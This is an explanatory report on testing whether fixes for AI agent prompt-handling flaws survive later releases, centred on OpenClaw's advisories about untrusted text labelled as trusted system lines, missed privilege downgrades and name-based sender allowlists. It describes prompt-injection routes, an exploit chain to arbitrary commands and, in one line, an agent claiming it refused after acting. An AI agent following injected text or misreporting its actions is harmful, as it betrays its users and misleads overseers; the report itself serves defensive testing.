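# Verifying that fixes for agent prompt-handling flaws stay fixed across releases

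## What a fix changes, and how it can fail later

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and other code carries them out. The model only reads and writes text. Ordinary software collects instructions, earlier conversation, files and tool output and joins them into one long input for the model, a step called context assembly. The harness is the code around the model that assembles its context, checks its requests and runs its tools.

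Some of the text joined into an agent's prompt comes from untrusted sources, through web pages, emails or shared documents. In prompt injection, the model follows such text as if it were an instruction from the user or developer. Researchers have reported these flaws since 2022, and vendors have published fixes for many of them. Verifying a fix means checking that it stops the reported attack when it is released and still does so several releases later, when developers have rewritten the code around it and perhaps replaced the model.

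### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks a calendar assistant what is scheduled for tomorrow. The harness adds the question to a list of messages, after the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the whole list to the model.

Each message has a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, uses the role to identify where a message came from and how much authority its instructions have. System messages from OpenAI outrank the developer's messages, which outrank the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. The application's harness assigns the role before the model reads the text, so the harness determines whether that text counts as the user's instruction or as data.

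The model replies with a request to call the calendar tool. The harness checks that the agent may use that tool, runs it, and appends the result as a new message. It then resends everything, including the system prompt and all earlier turns, as described in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how harnesses change between releases. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer. Real agents often combine more text than this in the prompt. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also loads instruction files written by third parties.

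Suppose one of tomorrow's entries is an invitation from a stranger, and its description asks for every event in the calendar to be turned green. The user only wanted a list, so if the model requests the recolouring, it has followed an injected instruction. The harness can still intervene, for instance by letting the agent read the calendar freely but asking the user before any change.

A correct role label does not rule out prompt injection. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker's data runs as a database command, and developers can prevent this with queries that keep data and commands apart. A language model has no such separation inside it. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and a label is a hint that training has taught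 it to weigh. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes.

### Where a fix can sit

After someone reports the green-calendar flaw, the developers write a patch, a code change meant to remove it. They also publish an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability that names the affected and fixed versions, often with a CVE or GitHub (GHSA) identifier. If they are careful, they add a regression test, which they rerun after each change to check that the fix still works. Every test needs an oracle, the rule for determining whether a run passed or failed. The information available to the oracle depends on where the fix is made.

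A fix may change how the assistant assembles its context. For example, version 1.0 might paste invitation descriptions into the user's message, while version 1.1 puts them in a tool message. A test can assemble the context from a sample invitation and check where the description appears. The test doesn't need a model, and its result is the same every time. Some projects test at this level. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) mentions one coding agent whose tests confirm that system, file and user text stay in a fixed order. Such a test cannot show whether the model will treat the text according to its label.

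The developers could instead put the fix in a check on actions, so that the harness refuses to recolour anything until the user confirms. They can test this by giving the harness a canned reply that requests the change and seeing whether it goes through. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes this technique of replacing the model with a fixed stand-in. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check of this type in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which looks for cases where information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer. Checks can also run in the operating system because, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, an agent that has followed an injected instruction must still make a system call to start a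 process or open a connection. David C favours safeguards of this kind, which constrain what the system can do whatever the model has read. However, they only cover actions, so a check on calendar changes won't detect the problem if the invitation persuades the model to leave a meeting out of its list.

The last place to make a fix is the model's training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an automated attacker, itself a trained model, found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against these attacks and rolled it out to all users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. A tester has no line of code to inspect for this kind of fix, so they have to test the agent's behaviour over repeated attempts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which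 is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate can be far from both zero and one. For example, an email attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

### Four ways to fail

Fixes that do not last are an old problem in ordinary software. Stone (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) that defenders had detected in use in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from the year before. For all of 2022, the count was 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. These figures are shares of the zero-days detected in use, not of all patches. The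 share of patches that fail is probably much lower.

Stone's nine cases also mix different failures, and the differences matter, because each calls for its own repair and its own test.

A reintroduced flaw is one that returns because a later change removed or disabled its fix. In the calendar assistant, a developer rewrites the invitation code for version 1.4, and the new code again pastes descriptions into the user's message. The best-documented real case is a memory flaw in Apple's Safari browser, whose history Stone (2022) traced in a separate post. The developers who fixed it in 2013 closed every path to the flaw, including paths the report had not mentioned, and added a test. In December 2016, a clean-up that touched 95 files removed the protection from one of those paths. The flaw remained for five years, until Apple patched it again in January 2022 after attackers had used it. When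 Stone ran the 2013 test against the vulnerable version, nothing crashed. The test did not detect the flaw because it used a different path, which other hardening had since closed.

A bypassed fix is still in place but does not stop a variant of the original attack. Version 1.1 puts the description in a tool message, as it should, but a sender who words the request differently still gets the calendar recoloured. The regression test passes, and its oracle is correct, because it checks only where the description was placed. Filters that look for known bad phrases are especially vulnerable to this; David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Fixes to conventional code can also be bypassed. One of Stone's nine was an iOS flaw whose patch checked that a size was not too large but not whether it was too small.

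An incomplete fix leaves the original attack working, or protects only some of the code paths with the flaw. For example, the calendar assistant might also send a morning summary built by separate code that the patch didn't change. A similar failure occurred in PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, though the flaw there concerned which local code files the framework would load as tools, not prompt handling. The first patch added a permission check in two places but missed a third that did the same job. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) ran harmless probes against both the reported path and the missed one. In version 4.6.31, the reported attack no longer worked, but the missed path still loaded the planted file. Version 4.6.32 blocked the file on both paths. Garware counted an attack as blocked only if a permitted load succeeded in the same run, since a broken test would also show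 no attack.

The vulnerability catalogue lists that leftover hole as a "patch bypass", but by the definitions here it is an incomplete fix, because that path had no permission check to bypass. PraisonAI's developers could copy a sound check to the place they had missed, whereas a true bypass would have meant rethinking the check itself. Developers also cannot count on automated scanners to find what a first patch left behind. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) tested models trained to detect vulnerable code and found that their detection rate fell by 7% to 28% on flaws that survived an incomplete fix. The models often classified a function the same way before, between and after the patches.

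Finally, a fix can exist without reaching the people who need it. For example, the calendar patch may be in the source code while the phone app still ships with version 1.0. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, described vulnerabilities in a graphics driver that the supplier had already fixed while phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo remained exposed. Published version information can also be wrong about which release contains a fix. The advisory record for PraisonAI's first patch lists 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but when Garware opened the published packages, the check was missing from 4.5.139 and first appeared in 4.5.140. For a file-writing flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, the official record listed no fixed version, and outside databases inferred that anything after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. Garware found that the flaw still worked in 1.11.0 and was blocked in 1.11.1. A test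 has to run on the package that users install, because one that runs only on the developers' source code would miss all of these problems.

These failures can look alike in advisories. A reader may see only a recurrence, meaning a new advisory for a class of flaw already patched in the same package, whether or not it is the same bug. Someone has to compare the code to know which failure caused it.

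### Why agents are hard to test

Agent projects put out new releases very often, and each release could undo a fix. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source coding agents between March 2025 and February 2026. Four of them averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code and 0.6 for GitHub's command-line tool. The researchers also ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, with the model held constant, and found that changes to context management were among those most often associated with a drop in quality. The project's automated checks caught none of the specific drops they traced. The study measured success at fixing bugs and the cost of doing so, not security, so it bears only indirectly on prompt injection. Still, many prompt-handling fixes are in context-management code, and that code breaks often. *AgentBug-Smith*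 (2026) presents a tool that automatically reproduces real harness bugs. Of the 200 bugs in the accompanying collection, Live-Harness-Bench, 30.5% involve context and memory.

Integrations add paths that a fix must cover. OpenClaw alone has 15 adapters for messaging platforms, each with its own code for deciding which senders to trust. Dai and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. They count these as places to review, not as confirmed flaws. Although 137 of the projects had conventional tests, only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

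The model usually comes from an outside supplier, which can replace it on its own schedule, as OpenAI did for every Atlas user at once. A label that worked with one model may work less well with the next. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had to host a model on their own server to be sure it stayed the same throughout their study.

Answers also vary between runs of the same model. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system, and that the final answer may look fine even when a tool call several steps earlier went wrong. A single passing run is therefore weak evidence that a fix works. If a patched agent still falls for an attack one time in twenty, and the runs are independent, ten attempts will all miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). It takes 59 attempts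 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, which is why some researchers prefer statistical tests that compare rates over many runs.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, gathered 2,888 published vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found only 41 in which the attack needs the model to do something. The rest are mostly ordinary software flaws that can be tested with ordinary tests. The 41 tend to be more severe, with just over half rated critical. The researchers wrote several variants of each of these attacks, because a published demonstration usually covers one route. They also replayed fixed attack text in place of live model output so that the results would not change from run to run. This replay tests the code that runs after the model, but only live runs can show whether the current model would still produce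 such a reply.

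## OpenClaw: outside text labelled as trusted messages

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's devices and answers through chat apps such as Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files and control a browser. In the first half of 2026, its developers fixed a series of context-assembly flaws and published an advisory for each, so an outsider can follow one kind of flaw through many releases.

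The project grew quickly. The first commit was on 25 November 2025, and by mid-February 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Its GitHub stars, a rough measure of interest, rose from 196,000 at that point to 372,800 on 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw*. The software company Panto counted 136 releases by 5 May, or about six a week since the first commit. OpenClaw numbers its stable releases by date, so 2026.4.8 is the release of 8 April 2026.

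### How OpenClaw assembles its context

OpenClaw rebuilds the system prompt for every run. The project's documentation page *Context* lists its contents: the available tools, the names and descriptions of installed skills (add-on instructions, often from third parties), the location of the working directory, the time, details of the machine and model, and a fixed set of files from the user's workspace. By default, OpenClaw includes up to 12,000 characters from each of these files. The model also receives the conversation so far, tool results and attachments.

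Some of this text comes from strangers. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the harness puts boundary markers around external content, notes its source, and removes strings that some models would process as the start of a new turn.

Other text arrives between the user's messages, when a background command finishes, a scheduled job ends, or an outside service wakes the agent through a webhook (an address that accepts automatic notifications). In the versions that the April advisories cover, OpenClaw queued a note about each event and added it to the context at a later turn. That turn could be a heartbeat, which OpenClaw starts by itself so that the model can raise anything that needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the usual interval as 30 minutes.

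These notes appeared in the prompt as lines labelled "System:", which marked them as OpenClaw's own. A note containing text from elsewhere was supposed to be labelled "System (untrusted):" instead. The harness also tracked whether each run had the owner's privileges. When a heartbeat picked up untrusted text, the harness was supposed to withdraw those privileges for that run, a step the advisories call the owner downgrade. OpenClaw could therefore mishandle an event in two separate ways, by mislabelling the text or by running the turn with the wrong privileges.

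### February 2026: four first reports

The earliest fix came in version 2026.2.3. OpenClaw had been copying Slack channel metadata (information about a channel rather than its messages) into the system prompt. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), published on 19 February in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes untrusted metadata being treated as "higher-trust system input". This broke the rule that text outsiders can influence should not sit among the developer's instructions.

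The next flaw was in OpenClaw's logging. When a connection to the gateway, its central server process, closed early, OpenClaw logged some of the request's headers, whoever had sent them. If the user later gave the log to a model for help with debugging, the model would also receive any text a stranger had put in those headers. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), dated 17 February, lists 2026.2.13 as the fixed version. It describes the headers as logged without being neutralised or limited in length, so the fix presumably does both. The severity score is only 3.1 out of 10 because the harm depends on a model reading the log.

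An advisory a day later covered messages between agents in different OpenClaw sessions. OpenClaw stored these messages with the user's role and no record of where they came from, so the receiving agent could mistake another agent's text for the user's own instruction. This broke the rule that only the user's words should have the user's authority.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace this more elaborate fix through the code. OpenClaw still stores the message under the user's role, because model providers require user and assistant turns to alternate, but it now adds a field recording whether the message came from an external user, another session or OpenClaw's internal system. When the harness rebuilds the history for the model, it puts a short note in front of any message from another session, and the feature that builds the agent's memory skips such messages. A test of this fix should include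 a conversation saved by an older version, because messages stored before the upgrade would lack the new field unless OpenClaw went back and added it.

GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) gives 2026.2.13 as the first fixed release but links to the release page for 2026.2.12. The mistake is harmless if 2026.2.12 already contained the fix, but someone would have to test that package to find out.

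The last of the February flaws involved the path of the working directory, which OpenClaw includes in the system prompt to tell the model where it is working. Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw copied the path unchanged, although a directory name can contain line breaks and invisible formatting characters. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (18 February 2026), an attacker who got OpenClaw to run in a directory with such a name could break the prompt's structure and insert instructions. This violated the rule that a value supplied as data should not be able to change the layout of the prompt around it. The fix strips these characters when the path enters a prompt and, as a second safeguard, when OpenClaw works out the path. It depends on the path being safe in the system prompt once those characters are gone.

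Each of these four advisories is the first report of a different route into the context, so none of them shows that an earlier fix failed.

### April 2026: the System channel

The April reports concerned heartbeats and system events. In the first, dated 2 April in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33871* (2026), a heartbeat could inherit the owner's status from its context and so bypass the sandbox meant to confine it. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.31.

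Two advisories about labels followed on 9 April. OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes text from wake-up webhooks that entered the prompt as a trusted System line. The sender had to be authenticated, but only had permission to wake the agent, not to instruct it. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes background command output that was labelled as trusted in the same way. Output should not be treated as OpenClaw's own statement just because OpenClaw ran the command. Both advisories list 2026.4.2 as the last affected version and 2026.4.8 as the fixed one. Both also link to the same snapshot of the whole project, so a reader cannot tell from them which code change fixed which flaw.

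The background-output advisory also reports that when a local background command finished, the event missed "the intended `exec-event` downgrade". The developers had already written code to lower the trust of such events, but this path did not trigger it. According to the advisory, they re-checked the fix before publication, including with regression tests for this boundary. Anyone who installed 2026.4.8 had good reason to think that both problems were fixed.

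Eight days later, OSV's *GHSA-g375-h3v6-4873* (2026) reported that the owner downgrade missed local background commands when they finished. The flaw affects versions from 2026.3.31 up to, but not including, 2026.4.10. These include 2026.4.8, which had been listed as fixed the week before.

Either the 2026.4.8 fix or the March fix for inherited privileges was incomplete, but the advisories don't make clear which. The most natural reading is that 2026.4.8 corrected the label but left the privileges wrong. However, the two advisories may use "downgrade" for two different mechanisms. In that case, 2026.4.8 fixed everything it was supposed to, and the remaining flaw is a gap in the March fix. The affected range starts at the release that contained the March fix, which suggests that the owner downgrade was introduced then and never covered local commands.

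It is unlikely that the repair failed to reach the package that users install. This was possible in principle, because the developers ran their 9 April check on the main development branch and not on the package. But the repair in 2026.4.10 consisted of new code, which extended the detection of finished commands to the formats that local background commands use and added tests for them.

VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Missed Async Exec Completion Events in Heartbeat Owner Downgrade* classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The detection code recognised certain kinds of event, and any event it did not recognise kept the owner's privileges. The fix is better described as incomplete than bypassed, because the text that got past the check came from a separate path in OpenClaw's own code and nobody had to disguise it.

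The downgrade also missed wake-up webhooks. CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026), an advisory of 17 April republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists versions from 2026.4.7 as affected and 2026.4.14 as fixed. It does not explain this odd starting point. A change in 2026.4.7 may have broken a working protection, which would make this a reintroduced flaw. Or 2026.4.7 may have been the first release to label wake-up events as untrusted, in which case earlier releases had no such label for the downgrade to miss. The advisories of 9 April do not settle the question, because they leave the releases between 2026.4.2 and 2026.4.8 unclear.

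The repair in 2026.4.14 relied less on recognising kinds of event. *CVE-2026-43566*, the security company Miggo's reading of the patch, describes two checks. The harness reads the trust flag on every waiting event and searches the assembled text for the untrusted label. If it finds untrusted content, it withdraws the owner's privileges.

Both checks depend on earlier code having marked the event correctly, and two more advisories describe cases where it had not. On 17 April, according to GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026), the project disclosed that agent hooks, a related kind of webhook, could also turn outside text into trusted system events. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* reports that version 2026.4.10 cleans the hook names and marks the events as untrusted. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) dates the second disclosure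 to 25 April. It concerned the results of scheduled jobs started by a webhook, which OpenClaw added to the main session without a flag, and an event without a flag counted as trusted. Version 2026.4.20 preserves the flag, according to Corgea's *Isolated cron awareness events were recorded as trusted system events*. The developers rated this flaw low severity because a wrong label does not by itself bypass OpenClaw's tool limits or its sandbox.

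Whether these two count as incomplete fixes depends on how broadly the original flaw is defined. If the flaw was trusting text from wake-up webhooks, 2026.4.8 fixed it and the agent hooks were a new problem. If it was trusting text from any webhook, 2026.4.8 fixed only one of several paths. Under either definition, these two are recurrences, as are the April label flaws generally, because OpenClaw had first patched the placement of outside text in a system-level position in February.

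GitLab's *CVE-2026-53816* (2026), a later advisory dated 2 July, describes a different kind of flaw, involving nodes, the devices that a user pairs with OpenClaw to run commands. Before version 2026.5.18, a paired node could report an event for a command without enough evidence that OpenClaw had authorised it. An attacker already had to control a paired node. Correct labels would not have helped, because the flaw concerned who may create an event. The advisory does not indicate that an earlier fix had failed.

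OpenClaw has since reorganized this part of the program. According to its current heartbeat documentation, local command completions and immediate webhook wake-ups enter the ordinary reply queue and use the session's current permissions. Heartbeats still handle completions from paired nodes.

SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reports a still earlier incomplete fix. According to the article, OpenClaw patched a one-click takeover flaw (CVE-2026-25253) in 2026.1.29, but researchers at Depthfirst and Snyk found the fix incomplete because an attacker could still get around the Docker sandbox (CVE-2026-24763). OpenClaw fixed that in 2026.1.30. The context advisories mention neither flaw, so they cannot confirm this account. The article also does not say that the one-click attack still worked in 2026.1.29, so the sandbox bypass may be a separate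 flaw that an attacker would use alongside the first.

### Trust decided at each call site

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University looked for the cause in OpenClaw's design. They collected the 470 advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, and the remaining 247 came later. The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation occurs, mapped those parts to the stages of an attack, and compared the code before and after the patch for representative cases.

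The study places 11 advisories, or 2.3%, in the agent's context window, compared with 121 in the gateway and 119 in the adapters for messaging platforms. These 11 are probably not all the flaws that put outside text in a trusted position. A flaw in which webhook code mislabels an event could reasonably be filed under the gateway, and the collection ends two days before the advisories of 17 April. The study describes only five of the context advisories individually.

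Its main argument is that OpenClaw decided what to trust separately at each call site, meaning each place in the program that calls a particular function. Fixing one call site therefore doesn't fix the others. The developers of each part assumed that its input came from a cooperative source, which was often reasonable for that part alone. For context assembly, they assumed that a channel's description or a file path is only information, but a model may read it as an instruction.

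The researchers' strongest example comes from outside context assembly. It combines three flaws, each fixed separately, in the server address used for outgoing messages, the address used by an agent's tool, and a remote command that could edit the list of approved programs. Together they formed a route from the model's tool call to running arbitrary commands on the user's machine, and no single check covered the whole route. The study concludes that attacks that combine layers this way resist repairs made within one layer. It recommends attaching a provenance tag, a record of origin, to every string that enters the context, and having the harness check the tag before allowing a tool call.

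The April advisories fit this argument well, and several of them appeared after the study's cut-off, so the researchers did not build the argument around them. Between 2026.4.8 and 2026.4.20 the developers repaired one route after another. The argument is about the class of flaw, though, and local repairs can still close the routes they cover. Repairing any necessary link would have broken that particular three-part attack. The researchers also did not build and test the central design they recommend. OpenClaw's trust flag was already a simple provenance tag, and the scheduled-job flaw arose because some code left it off, so a tag only helps if the harness distrusts anything without one.

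### Testing the rule without a model

All the label flaws break the same rule, that untrusted text must never enter the trusted channel. A test can check this rule by inspecting only the assembled context, as with the calendar assistant's message roles.

Take the background-output flaw. The tester picks a harmless phrase that would not occur by chance, say "violet teapot 417", and simulates a local background command that finishes with this phrase as its output. The test then starts a heartbeat, lets the harness assemble the context, and stops at the point where the harness would contact the model. It now has the finished text and the run's privileges to inspect. The oracle has three conditions:

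- The phrase appears somewhere in the context. Without this condition, a harness that lost the event would pass.
- Every occurrence is inside a block labelled as untrusted.
- The run does not have the owner's privileges.

A second run serves as a control. It contains only a notice that OpenClaw wrote itself, which must keep its trusted label and leave the privileges unchanged. Without this control, a harness that treated everything as untrusted would also pass.

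The same test can then send the phrase through every other route. Nobody has published results for such a test, but the affected versions listed in the advisories imply what the results would be. The table shows the condition that would fail in each release. "Pass" means that no advisory discussed above lists a fault.

| Route | 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.8 | 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.14 | 2026.4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
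| Local background command | label, privileges | privileges | pass | pass | pass |
| Wake-up webhook | label | privileges | privileges | pass | pass |
| Agent hook | label | label | pass | pass | pass |
| Scheduled job started by a webhook | label | label | label | label | pass |

A test that checked only labels, and only on the first two routes, would have passed on 2026.4.8. The full version would have failed on all four routes that day, exposing the faults that the developers took another twelve days to finish fixing. It would also take little effort to repeat at every release.

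The list of routes may be incomplete, because a developer who forgets a route when writing the harness may well forget it when writing the test. To reduce this risk, another test can queue an event with no trust flag and check that the harness labels it untrusted. If that test passes, events from a new route whose author forgets the flag will also be labelled untrusted. The forged node events need a separate test, which reports a finished command that OpenClaw never requested and checks that the harness rejects the report.

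A test's expected results also have to come from the rule, not from what the code currently does. In existing tests for OpenClaw's checks on who may send the agent messages, the expected results had matched behaviour that later advisories described as a flaw.

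## OpenClaw's sender checks: tests that approved the flaw

Anyone can message a Telegram bot, so an OpenClaw user who connects the agent to Telegram has to decide whose messages it should act on. OpenClaw handles this with an allowlist of approved senders. When a message arrives, the adapter for that messaging service checks the list and drops the message if the sender isn't on it.

This check runs before context assembly. If a stranger gets past it, their text enters the prompt as a user message, and the model will reasonably follow it. A test of the prompt's labels still passes, because every label is correct.

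Messaging services usually give each account a permanent ID and a name that the owner can change. In early 2026, many of OpenClaw's adapters accepted either one when checking a sender against the user's list of approved senders. A user who put "alice" on the list approved Alice's account and any other account that took that name.

### What the tests expected

The Telegram adapter had a test for this behaviour. Its title said that group messages from senders listed by username get through, and the test passed if OpenClaw processed such a message once. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the developers who fixed the flaw kept the test but retitled it to say that OpenClaw blocks these messages, and changed the expected number of processed messages from one to zero.

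The old test could also have kept the flaw in place. A developer who noticed the danger and removed username matching would have seen that test fail, and might well have put the code back.

One advantage of a reversed test over a new one is that it is certain to fail on the old code. That code processed the message once, and the reversed test sends the same message under the same settings but expects it not to be processed. A new regression test may pass even on the flawed code, so someone has to run it on the last affected release and confirm that it fails. They should repeat this check later by temporarily removing the fix from the current version, because other changes can make a good test useless, as happened with Safari's test.

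The fix shipped in version 2026.2.14, according to GitHub's advisory of 18 February, *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026). Because many allowlists still contained usernames, the fix could have locked out legitimate users. OpenClaw therefore added a warning about such entries and a repair command that tries to replace each username with a numeric ID. The command can only look up a username's current holder, so it will approve the wrong person if the name has already passed to someone else, and users should check the results.

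The separately installed plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations host themselves, had the same flaw. The function that compared senders with the allowlist took both an ID and a display name, and returned which of them had matched. The developers had evidently chosen to accept names, and their tests confirmed that name matching worked. The fix removed the display name from the function's inputs and from the three calls to it, and removed "name" from the possible results.

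OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, whose compiler checks that each value has the type the code declares for it. The compiler now reports an error for code that still relies on a match by name. This check takes almost no effort and covers callers that no test exercises. However, IDs and display names are both typed as plain text, so the compiler would accept a call that passed a name in place of an ID. Giving IDs their own type would let the compiler catch that mistake.

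GitHub's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the Nextcloud flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the Telegram flaw scored 6.9 on the same scale. The Nextcloud flaw probably scored higher because Nextcloud users can change their display names at any time, while a Telegram username is unique, so an attacker has to wait for its owner to give it up.

### Thirteen advisories for one mistake

Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the 35 adapter advisories in their February snapshot, which excludes anything reported later. The affected adapters also included Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Of the other 22 advisories, ten involved incoming requests that the adapter accepted without properly verifying their origin, and twelve involved leaked credentials or injected content.

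The researchers attribute this to the design fault they see throughout OpenClaw, where each part of the program decides for itself what to trust. All the affected services document which identifiers are permanent, so the information was available. But people see names on the screen and would naturally type those into a list.

This explanation is convincing, but copying would explain the repetition just as well. The study treats the adapters as independent work, yet the Telegram and Nextcloud functions are so alike that one may have been adapted from the other.

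According to the study, a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. It probably would have, but only on the paths that called it. The later advisories also involve paths where a correct comparison was not enough.

### The February repair and the startup path

OpenClaw's developers did try to fix the problem across adapters. Their 24 February code change, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)* (OpenClaw, 2026), covers Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC. It made these adapters match senders by stable identifiers unless the user turned on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

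This was the second Discord repair in days. Version 2026.2.22 had added warnings and preferred IDs where it could find them, but name-based entries "remain supported for compatibility", according to GitHub's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4*. A test of that release could not have required OpenClaw to refuse names, because the project had decided to keep accepting them.

The February change reversed more tests. A Google Chat test had required an email address on the allowlist to match, and an IRC test had required the same for a nickname. Both now require a refusal by default and a match only when the dangerous setting is on.

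The developers also turned on name matching for another Google Chat test, which checks that an email address missing from the list gets no match. With that setting off, OpenClaw ignores every email entry, so the test would have passed even if the comparison were broken.

Even so, the mistake surfaced again in June, when the security engineer Philip Garabandic reported five flaws of this kind. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* places them in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. Garabandic found them with a tool that turns past advisories into search patterns for source code. Only one pattern matched anything, and it matched all five adapters.

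According to VPNCentral, an adapter might correctly check the sender's permanent ID whenever a message arrived. But when OpenClaw started, it looked up the names on the allowlist and replaced them with IDs. If a stranger's account had one of those names at that moment, OpenClaw could add the stranger's permanent ID to the list. Every later check would then work as designed and let the stranger in.

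OpenClaw's February change included Slack, Discord and Teams, although IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) gives the impression that OpenClaw had fixed only Telegram. The Slack documentation revised in that change mentions that OpenClaw looks up allowlist entries at startup, two lines above the new statement that it matches senders by ID first. If VPNCentral's account is right, the February repair was incomplete for these three services because it protected the comparison but not the step that filled in the allowlist. A test that called only the comparison function would have passed both before and after the June findings.

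Several advisories appear to correspond to Garabandic's report. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) covers Discord and lists 2026.5.7 as the fixed version, while OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) covers Zalo contacts and lists 2026.5.3. GitHub's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) for Slack and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) for Matrix followed on 2 July. OffSeq's *GHSA-7hxm-f538-3xp6* lists the Matrix flaw as fixed in 2026.5.7 too. Matrix had an earlier advisory about display names in March, OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026), so the Matrix flaw was a recurrence under any definition.

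### Testing the rule instead of the report

The flaw also recurred in Nextcloud Talk, this time through room names rather than sender names. GitHub's *GHSA-XHQ5-45PM-2GJR* (2026), published on 26 March, concerns the list of approved chat rooms. OpenClaw identified rooms by name, although two rooms can have similar names and Nextcloud gives each one a permanent token. The February fix had only removed the sender's name from one function, so it did not prevent this. Zalo's adapter had the same problem with group names, according to GitHub's *GHSA-f5mf-3r52-r83w* (2026).

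A regression test written from the February report would send a message from a stranger called "alice" and expect a refusal. It would keep passing while the room flaw remained. The underlying rule is that OpenClaw should not base any access decision on a name that an outsider can choose or reuse. A tester who starts from that rule has to ask which access decisions the adapter makes, and would quickly see that some of them concern rooms.

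A shared test suite applies that rule to every adapter. Each adapter's developer supplies a small piece of code that builds a fake message for that service, with a chosen ID, name and room. The suite runs the same cases on each adapter, and the project rejects any new adapter that fails. With one test per bug, by contrast, a new adapter has no security tests until somebody reports a flaw.

The table sets out a possible suite, with the published flaws that each case should have exposed.

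| Case | Expected result | Flaws it should have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sender, listed by permanent ID | The message reaches the agent | None (this guards against a check that refuses everyone) |
| Stranger whose name matches an entry | The message does not reach the agent | The 13 early advisories |
| The same stranger, after OpenClaw restarts | The message does not reach the agent | The five findings of June |
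| Approved sender in a room with an approved room's name | The message does not reach the agent | Nextcloud Talk and Zalo, March |
| Stranger's message in a thread where an approved sender replies | Only the approved sender's text reaches the model | Slack, April |
| User outside the command allowlist presses a button in a chat | No command runs | Telegram, July |

The last two cases are included because a correct check does not help if OpenClaw skips it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) describes how, before version 2026.4.2, an approved Slack user's reply could bring other people's messages from the same thread into the context. A test of the adapter's approval check would have correctly shown that those people were not approved, but their text still reached the model. In the Telegram case, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could mark a button press as coming from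 an authorised sender before checking the list of people allowed to run commands.

For this reason, the expected results in the table describe effects. OpenClaw's Google Chat adapter logs a line when it drops a message from an unapproved sender. A test that searched for that line would be easier to write, but it would fail whenever someone rephrased the log, and it would pass if OpenClaw logged the refusal and then processed the message anyway. Checking the wording of the model's replies has the same problems, since an agent can write that it has refused a request after running the tool.

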